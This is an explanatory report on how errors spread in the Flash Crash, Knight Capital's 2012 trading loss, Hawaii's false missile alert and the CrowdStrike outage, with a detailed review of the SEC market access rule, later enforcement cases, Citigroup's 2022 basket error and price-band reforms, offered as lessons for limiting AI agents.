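# Regulatory reforms after Knight Capital, the Flash Crash, Hawaii's false alert and CrowdStrike

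## The four failures and how each error spread

Single-action propagation is the spread of one action's effects through automated systems to many people or machines, with no further decision by whoever took the action. Someone places an order, sends a warning or publishes a file, and software carries out the remaining steps. The software is usually designed to do this, since a missile warning, for example, must reach many people at once to be useful. But it also spreads mistakes as quickly and widely as correct instructions.

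In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to the whole state. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. After each failure, regulators, legislatures or the companies themselves made changes that now interest people who design limits for AI agents. These agents are AI systems that send messages, spend money or change files through software tools.

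### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

An exchange is a marketplace, now mostly electronic, that matches buy and sell orders. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in a contract called the E-Mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes most of the report's summary.

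At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier sale the company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000.

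High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which pushed stock prices down too. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and the futures began to recover.

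The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, and orders to sell at any price were filled against stub quotes, which the SEC (2010) defined as offers so far from the market price that nobody intends them to trade. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and after the close the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades.

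People still dispute whether the one big sale caused the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the sale was 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed, widely named as the seller, said in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that it believed it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract during the fall.

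Both had an interest in saying so, and total volume is a poor measure for that afternoon. In the last seconds before the low, high-frequency firms did about 49% of the trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. With such middlemen left out, the regulators' figures for 2:32 to 2:45 show that sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net while buyers bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 of those 80,000, which is more than the gap between the two.

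The sale mattered a good deal, but it was probably not enough by itself to cause the crash. Buyers' waiting orders in the E-Mini had shrunk by 55% before it began, and the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts into a rising market without setting off a second collapse. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used account-level records of every E-Mini trade and found that the middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. That fits the regulators' account but doesn't independently confirm it, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the same study. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit", which still seems about right, since both the badly designed order and the fragile market contributed.

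### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker, a firm that passes investors' orders to the exchanges, and it handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight used an automated router that sent pieces of a customer's order to various exchanges until the order was filled. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one server, which still held a function unused since 2003. The new code reused the flag that activated that function. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was filled, and had not retested the function afterwards.

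When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders with no working check to stop it. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Staff searched for the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost over $460 million on those positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

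From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the disabled old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The market access rule, which requires brokers to run risk controls on orders before they reach an exchange, was fully in force when Knight failed, though it is often mistaken for a response to that failure. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, though the SEC postponed certain requirements to the end of that November. In October 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight lacked several of the controls that the rule already required, so its failure is better evidence of what happens when a large firm wrongly believes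 it complies with a rule than of what happens when no rule exists.

### Hawaii's false missile alert, 13 January 2018

In the United States, agencies authorized to write and send public warnings, such as state emergency offices and sheriff's offices, are called alert originators. There were 1,030 of them in February 2018, according to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Their messages go through IPAWS, which is run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). IPAWS authenticates each message, then sends it to televisions and radios through the Emergency Alert System and to mobile phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts.

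James Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave a minute-by-minute account of the morning for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees communications networks. At 8:05 a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone to the incoming shift. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had not heard "exercise" and had believed the attack was real. FCC staff could not interview this officer and did not vouch for the claim.

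At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. Phones across the state showed a message that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII". A minute later the officer's own phone sounded, and the people in the room realised only then that the alert had gone to the public.

The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. A cancellation stops further transmission, but it does not remove messages already on people's screens or tell anyone that the danger is over. The first authoritative public correction came at 8:20 on Facebook and Twitter, 13 minutes after the alert. The correction through the alert systems did not go out until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no procedure for a false alert and spent part of that time reaching FEMA for advice, although DHS OIG noted that Hawaii did not need anyone's permission to send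 a correction. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

### The CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint security software, which the company calls a sensor, runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of an attack. On Windows, the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

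The sensor received two kinds of update. New versions of the program went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Small data files, which described new attack patterns for the existing program to look for, went out quickly and without those stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The file made the sensor read a value that was not there, which crashed Windows. Any Windows computer with a recent sensor was exposed if it was online and received the file during those 78 minutes, but Mac and Linux machines were unaffected.

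Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate counted only crash reports that customers had shared, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it still isn't sure how many devices were hit*. The small percentage also understates the disruption, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run critical services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* described television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and hospitals cancelling appointments.

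Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported at the time that the remedy was to start a machine in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the file. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Since that number ordinarily varies by about 1% from week to week, this was a nearly full recovery.

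### The path the four errors share

All four events went through the same six stages, and a reform could act at each one. On the surface, the events have little in common. Only two concern share trading, and in the fund's 2010 sale the algorithm did exactly what the fund had set it to do, so the sale was not a slip.

| Stage | Flash Crash | Knight | Hawaii | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A fund sets an algorithm to sell by volume alone | A technician misses one of eight servers | An officer selects a live alert during a drill | Engineers write a data file with a hidden fault |
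| Check before release | Exchange limits pass each small order | Checks sit before the router, with too little after it | The same officer confirms the alert | An automatic validator passes the file |
| Shared channel | The E-Mini market, then the stock exchanges | Knight's router and its links to exchanges | IPAWS, broadcasters and mobile carriers | CrowdStrike's update service |
| Automatic response | Rising volume speeds up the selling; other systems switch off | The router goes on trading for orders that are already full | Phones and televisions show the warning | Sensors load the file and Windows crashes |
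| Stop | Five-second automatic pause in futures, 13 minutes after the sale began | Staff halt the orders after about 45 minutes | Staff cancel the alert after 5 minutes | Staff withdraw the file after 78 minutes |
| Reversal | Prices recover; exchanges cancel the most extreme trades | Knight bears the loss on its unwanted positions | Corrections follow after 13 and 38 minutes | Crashed machines need repair; about 99% of sensors are back in ten days |

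In each failure, the action passed some kind of check. The fund's orders, for example, entered the market in small quantities, so a limit on the size of a single order could not catch the danger, which came from their total size and speed.

The shared channels, meanwhile, worked. Hawaiian officials told DHS OIG that IPAWS had performed flawlessly, because it had quickly delivered an alert to many people in a particular area. CME Group likewise insisted that its markets had functioned properly throughout 6 May. But FEMA staff told the inspector general that they cannot tell a mistaken alert from a correct one, since only the agency that sends it knows what it meant to send. An exchange is in much the same position with an order. It can measure the order's size and how far the price has moved, but it cannot tell whether anyone meant to place the order. Checks on intent therefore have to be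 made near the origin, while limits on size, speed and reach naturally belong in the shared channel.

The futures market was the only one of the four systems in which an automatic safeguard, CME's five-second trading pause, made the decisive stop. It worked without anyone having to notice or diagnose the problem. In the other three cases, people had to diagnose the problem as it unfolded, and at Knight one of their attempted repairs multiplied the fault.

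Reversing an error can take much longer than stopping it. Hawaii took five minutes to stop its error and 38 to reverse it, while CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to stop its error and ten days to reverse it. Exchanges can cancel a trade because it is an entry in records that the parties have agreed to let the exchange correct. A fright or a missed hospital appointment can't be undone that way. Where reversal is slow or impossible, most of the protection has to come from the earlier stages.

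The Flash Crash fits the pattern least well. It meets the definition of single-action propagation because the fund made no further decisions once its algorithm was running. But after other traders' systems paused, their firms weighed the risks, and a significant number left the market entirely. Because these human decisions contributed to the damage, it is harder to say what any one safeguard would have prevented.

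### Four questions to ask of a reform

Almost any change made after a disaster can look sensible, because everyone now knows what went wrong. A stricter test asks how the change would perform against the next error, which will probably look different:

1. Does the reform act at a point the error must pass?
2. Does it work without the person who erred?
3. Does it hold whatever the cause?
4. Does it cap the damage?

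Trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture during the Flash Crash shows why it matters where a safeguard is placed. The New York Stock Exchange triggered a volatility pause in the stock, but orders went to other trading venues. At 2:47:54 p.m. Eastern time, Accenture traded at one cent, more than two minutes after the futures market had turned upwards. CME Group suggested that those venues may not have been fully coordinated with the New York exchange's rule. Orders can bypass a pause on a single exchange, so the safeguard needs to be at a gateway, a point that every action of a certain kind has to pass, as every alert bound for Hawaii's phones had to pass through IPAWS.

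Hawaii's false alert shows most clearly why it matters to ask about the person who erred. The alert software had a limited safeguard, a prompt that read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" If the officer's statement is true, the honest answer was yes. A confirmation step can catch an accidental click, but not a false belief held by the person confirming. The same limit applies to any safeguard that relies on the operator to notice the problem, since an operator who had noticed it would not have gone ahead.

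Knight could have learned from an error ten months before its collapse. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, for any reason. The collapse had a different cause, and the SEC later faulted Knight for making changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

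A cap sets the maximum damage in advance, and it works even when every other safeguard has failed and nobody understands the fault. It can limit the money lost, how far a price moves or the number of machines affected. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, and waited to see the result, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

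The most important question is whether an error can bypass the reform altogether, because if it can, the other three answers hardly matter. A reform that fails only the question about cause may still be well worth having, since known faults come back and a specific fix is often cheap.

The test does not measure the harm a control can do or whether anyone has installed it. A limit that holds whatever the cause will sometimes block a correct action, and delay is dangerous when the missile is real or when the attack that a security update describes is already under way. On paper, the market access rule does well on all four questions because it requires systematic controls that stop orders before they reach an exchange once they pass a pre-set limit on the firm's capital, whoever or whatever generated them. Yet the rule had been binding on Knight for more than a year when the firm's failure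 occurred on the morning of 1 August 2012.

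## Checking orders before they reach the market: the SEC's market access rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. Everyone else has to trade through a broker, so brokers are well placed to catch mistaken orders. By 2010, however, some brokers had stopped checking. They lent customers their market participant identifier, the code that shows an exchange which firm is behind an order, and the customers' computers sent orders straight to the exchange. The SEC (2010) described the code as "a special pass". The industry called access without any checks "naked" or unfiltered access.

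Direct access saved customers time, kept their strategies private and cut their costs. The broker remained legally responsible for every order sent under its code, yet it might not know about the trading or be able to stop it. Some brokers accepted customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that set out the final market access rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning trading algorithm. Algorithms could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. If one kept repeating orders averaging 300 shares at $20 a share, and staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's router failed in much the same way 21 months later and ran for 45 minutes.

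Rule 15c3-5 ended unfiltered, or "naked", access by requiring automatic checks before any order leaves the broker. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, so the Flash Crash that May did not prompt it, although the SEC cited the crash in the final release as a sign of how fast trouble can spread. Some firms wanted the rule to cover only unfiltered access. The SEC refused because a computer fault or a typing error can happen at any broker, including one trading with its own money. Knight's failure supports the SEC's reasoning, since the faulty orders came from Knight's own router and a rule aimed only at customers with unfiltered access would not have applied to them.

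### Limits on credit and capital

The rule first requires brokers to cap the total money at risk. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its software must reject any order that would exceed either limit. Where appropriate, the broker should add narrower limits for particular securities or industries.

The SEC required brokers to count an order towards the limit when they send it. It rejected one commenter's request to count only completed trades, because a broker is already exposed to the loss by the time a trade is complete. Some strategies involve cancelling most orders before they trade, so a broker may discount unfilled orders using a model of how many are likely to be filled, as long as it keeps checking the model against results.

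The limit also has to cover all the exchanges a customer uses, taken together. A broker can divide a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it cannot raise the limit at one exchange because the customer hasn't used the full amount at another. If it did, the customer's total across the five could exceed $1 million.

According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had no automatic block to enforce a limit for the firm as a whole. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had not yet traded. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, where the unwanted trades piled up on 1 August 2012. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

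As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen called PMON, which showed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate. Even with accurate figures, staff would have struggled to find where the positions came from, because the holding account mixed positions from several parts of the business.

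A rough calculation from Knight's final positions shows how much difference a working link would have made:

- Total unwanted positions: $3.5 billion bought + $3.15 billion sold = $6.65 billion
- Average growth over 45 minutes: $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second
- Time to reach the account's limit: $2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

The rate varied, and positions may well have grown more slowly at first because the fault began on one server and later spread to the other seven. Even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

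A $2 million limit might have been too tight to enforce automatically. The router carried 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and halting it every time a few million dollars of unmatched trades built up could have needlessly disrupted many customers' orders. The rule required a looser limit, based on the capital of the whole firm. At the average rate at which Knight's positions grew, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses had been in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. Almost any enforced limit would have prevented most of the loss.

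### Wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicates

A broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is implausible or they seem to repeat earlier orders. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. A check against the current market price would catch this error.

Duplicate orders are harder to filter. Some firms pointed out that a customer may have good reasons to send many similar orders, and that a crude filter would reject genuine ones. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers set the filter according to each customer's type of business and past trading.

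The rule covers orders that are excessive one at a time "or over a short period of time", and the second condition is the one that mattered at Knight. The router's 4 million trades averaged fewer than 100 shares each, so no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. The problem was their number, since they all came from 212 small customer orders.

The SEC found that Knight had controls in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some orders inside the firm. These all came before the router, so the fault arose after the last effective check. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were completely filled, but it did not pass this information to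 the router.

Only one price check covered the router's output. It limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price available when the router received the customer's order. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were. Even if it had applied, it could not have caught mistaken orders at ordinary prices.

The best of the missing checks would have been to compare the number of shares a customer asked for with the number already bought or sold. It needs only those two numbers, and it would have caught the fault even if no one knew about old code or reused flags. But it has to run after the last piece of software that can create or multiply orders.

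### Who controls the checks

Before the rule, a broker could leave customers to check their own orders. The rule requires the broker to keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from a vendor or an exchange, and a vendor can run it on its own premises. But the vendor must be independent of the customer, the broker must be able to monitor the checks in real time, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. The SEC added that a broker must investigate for itself whether the software works and may not rely on the supplier's word, even if the supplier is an exchange.

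The SEC allowed one exception. A broker with market access may, by contract, hand certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. One such check is whether the customer is barred from trading a particular stock. The broker with market access must keep control of the financial limits and remains responsible for all the checks and limits.

Several firms argued that exchanges should run some of the checks, since an exchange could treat every order alike. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but kept the main duty on brokers. This makes sense for shares. Knight's router spread its orders over several trading venues, and each venue saw only the orders it received, while Knight could see all of them.

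The rule works only if brokers carry it out, and some did not. Wedbush, a brokerage firm, gave market access to overseas traders it did not know. SEC staff warned the firm about this in a letter and in face-to-face meetings, but it still failed to put the required controls in place. It later paid a $2.44 million penalty.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, examines firms for compliance with the rule. In findings from 2021, FINRA's *Market Access* described firms that relied on vendors' tools to check orders without knowing how the tools worked. Some let a trading venue set the capital limits for their bond orders, and a few were not sure what those limits were.

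### New code, ignored e-mails and a harmful repair

The rule requires brokers to manage the risks of market access, including operational ones. The SEC applied this general duty to how a broker installs software and what its staff do in a crisis, although the rule's list of specific checks mentions neither.

Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing new code, but the team responsible for the router had none, and nobody required a second technician to check the work. The SEC concluded that a double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. It would have been the cheapest of the missing safeguards and also the narrowest, because a second technician can confirm that all eight servers have the new code but is unlikely to notice a fault in the code itself.

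Knight's systems had detected the problem and sent 97 e-mails about it, but nobody had the job of reading and acting on them. Staff did not act on the e-mails before the market opened or use them to diagnose the fault afterward. The SEC found that a procedure for including such messages in Knight's monitoring could also have prevented the losses.

Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router if trading went wrong. The technology team searched for the cause while orders continued to go out. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which was a reasonable guess because undoing the latest change is a common first step when software fails. But customers' orders still carried the flag that activated the old function, and without the new code, all eight servers now ran that function. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever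 the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to do this.

### The annual review and the chief executive's certificate

At least once a year, a broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Firms asked the SEC to let a compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer, to make the most senior managers responsible for the controls.

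Knight carried out its reviews but missed the gaps in its controls. According to the SEC, staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned or consider that PMON could not stop an order. Their written description of the controls remained incomplete for a year after the rule took effect. In July 2012, in one of their last corrections, they added the desk that had traded on test data the previous October.

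The certificate was also defective. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. This was a drafting mistake, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was in compliance. Even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, because Knight's controls did not comply with the rule.

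The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, routers, capital limits and incident response plans. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the firm's trading losses, so it was unlikely to change the behavior of a broker that had ignored the risk of losing that much.

The SEC first charged a chief executive over the certificate in December 2016, in a case concerning Wilson-Davis, a small broker in Utah. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (SEC, 2016), found certificates for three successive years improper. The SEC found that the chief executive had signed with "little-to-no awareness of the rule", without knowing who at the firm was responsible for compliance, and without making reasonable inquiries about the annual review. The penalty was $25,000.

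The firm's controls, like its certificates, were weak. In his commentary *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*, the lawyer Nihal Patel noted that the firm had no automatic block on orders above set limits on capital, price or size, although the head trader watched trading in real time. But the case centred on improper short sales and involved no runaway order. It established that a chief executive who signs a certificate blindly can be punished. It is much harder to tell whether the certificate has ever led a chief executive to find and repair a weak control.

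### Limits too high to stop anything

Unlike Knight, Merrill Lynch had connected its orders to hard limits, which block an order outright, but the limits were so high that they rarely blocked anything. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April and May 2013, mistaken orders sent shares of Qualys and Anadarko Petroleum down 99% before they recovered within seconds. Another order lowered Google's share price by nearly 3% in less than a second.

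For one stock, Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order, about 63 times the roughly 79,000 shares that traded on a typical day. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut these by 99.8%, to 50,000, which suggests that the business had never needed such high limits. According to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, on the legal blog SEC Actions, most orders from the desk serving large investors also faced a limit of $250 million each.

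Merrill paid $12.5 million, the largest penalty under the rule at the time, without admitting or denying the findings. In earlier cases, Goldman Sachs had paid $7 million, Latour Trading $5 million and Morgan Stanley $4 million. A Merrill representative told Fox Business, in *Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*, that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the firm knew of no client who had been harmed. If so, the exchanges had to correct mistakes that Merrill should have caught.

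The case exposed a weakness in the kind of review that Knight had carried out. A limit of 5 million shares passes a review that checks only whether a limit exists and works as intended. To find the flaw, reviewers would have to test whether the limit would stop a plausible mistake. Steven Lofchie (2016), in *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations*, similarly concluded that brokers should take the time to work out whether their controls ought to have stopped a given order before it reached the market.

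### Citigroup's mistaken basket, May 2022

The most detailed public record of hard limits and dismissible warnings acting on the same error concerns Citigroup's London trading firm. British rules, like the SEC's, require trading firms to have effective controls suited to their business. In May 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million.

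On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. The result was a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the amounts at each stage:

| Stage | What happened | Value |
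|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The trader creates 349 orders | $444 billion |
| Hard limits | Software cancels 58 orders | $248 billion stopped |
| Dismissible warnings | The trader overrides them, and 291 orders go on | $196 billion passed |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Seven orders fail because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion stopped |
| Trading | Automatic checks suspend 242 orders | $163 billion stopped |
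| Market | The algorithm sells shares until the trader cancels | $1.4 billion sold |

Hard limits stopped 56% of the basket at the first stage. The other 44% triggered only warnings, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click. The software put 711 messages into a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could continue without scrolling down. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages concerned hard limits and the rest were warnings that a trader could override. The law firm Linklaters suggested in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that the design may have trained traders to click through.

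A second window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This was less careless than it looks, because the trader had checked one figure beforehand and it had seemed right. The FCA found that a data feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 for the index. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which is what a trader selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. The missing data also disabled the warning about the basket's total value, which showed only that the total "cannot be found". Software should refuse to send an order if it cannot work out the order's size, but this software let the trader continue.

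The most important gap was the lack of a hard limit on a basket's total value. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, so an order for $1.9 billion could pass even when hundreds of others went with it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on total basket value since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. A $4 billion limit would have stopped this error because the error was so large, but it is nearly 70 times what the trader intended to sell, and a mistaken basket worth $3 billion could have passed.

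People were no better at catching the error than they had been at Knight. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, according to the PRA. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The trader had found the error alone, after noticing that the desk's overall position was wrong.

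The algorithm's slow pace did much to contain the damage. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in about 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. That was still 24 times the intended sale. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first orders, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Within two weeks, the firm had set a hard limit of $4 billion on baskets in London and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also repaired a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. Staff had loosened that control from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. FINRA's examiners had found the same failing in the United States, and FINRA has reminded firms to reverse temporary changes to limits.

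### Who should choose the numbers

The market access rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves each broker to set its own limits. The objection is that trading firms have a reason to set them high, since every rejected order may lose them business and other investors bear part of the cost of a mistake. Merrill and Citigroup both set limits that let huge errors through. The SEC established that Merrill's limits were unreasonable only after they had failed repeatedly. The PRA had been criticising Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, but the erroneous order still went out in 2022.

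The SEC replied that a broker serving small investors needs different controls from one serving high-frequency traders, so no single standard could suit both. The two cases support this. Citigroup adopted a limit of $250 million per order as a repair, but Merrill had used the same limit on most orders from one of its desks, and in that case it was given as an example of a limit set too high. A limit that is reasonable for shares in a giant company is far too high for shares in a small one, and how well it works also depends on the other limits in place.

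A regulator could avoid this difficulty by prescribing the form of a limit but not its level. Citigroup already had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume for orders that bypassed its algorithms. The FCA found that the same limit on orders sent to the algorithms would have cancelled the whole mistaken basket. For the stock in Merrill's case, it would have capped an order at about 75,000 shares instead of 5 million.

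But a limit of this kind would also stop some genuine orders. In 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding equal to one and a half days' normal trading in a stock, and a 95% limit would have rejected the order. (Citigroup mishandled the order, sending part of the purchase to the closing auction without the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million.) Firms need a way to allow large orders like this, perhaps with approval from someone other than the trader, but giving that approval can become as automatic as clicking through a pop-up.

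The CFTC, which regulates futures such as the E-Mini, considered a more detailed approach but abandoned it. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT (for "automated trading"), would have required specific controls at trading firms, exchanges and the brokers that clear the firms' trades, including caps on the size of orders and on how fast a firm could send them. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC and keep their source code available for it to inspect, which the industry strongly opposed.

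In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must put every electronic order through its own checks before the order can trade. It must also promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The principles set no numbers, and the accompanying guidance accepts controls that are "reasonably designed", the same standard the SEC uses.

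The main difference is that the SEC's rule makes brokers responsible for checking orders, while the CFTC's principles make exchanges responsible. This partly reflects how the two markets work. A futures contract usually trades on a single exchange, so that exchange can check every order for it. Shares in one company trade in many places, and the broker has a better view of what a customer is doing across all of them. A careless broker cannot switch off an exchange's check, but an exchange knows less about how much a given customer can afford to lose.

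American brokers still have trouble with the market access rule 15 years after the SEC adopted it. FINRA's annual report on what its examiners find at brokerage firms devotes a section to the rule (FINRA, 2025).

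## Limiting how far prices can move: price bands, pauses and market-wide halts

Some mistaken orders will get past the broker that should have stopped them, so US exchanges also limit how far an order can move a price. If a stock's price moves too far too quickly, the exchanges refuse to trade the stock at the new price, and if the price stays there, they stop trading the stock for five minutes. If the whole market falls far enough, they stop trading all stocks. The exchanges don't need to know why a price moved or whose order moved it to apply these limits.

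### From single-stock breakers to price bands

Five weeks after the Flash Crash, on 10 June 2010, the exchanges began introducing circuit breakers for single stocks. If a stock moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. Orders could no longer avoid a pause on one exchange by going to another, as they had in Accenture's shares.

But the breaker acted only after the damaging trade had gone through, so one mistaken trade at an absurd price could stop trading in a healthy company. According to Moise (2023), who studied the breakers as an economist at the SEC, the two main problems were that large stocks were halted too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and that the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly.

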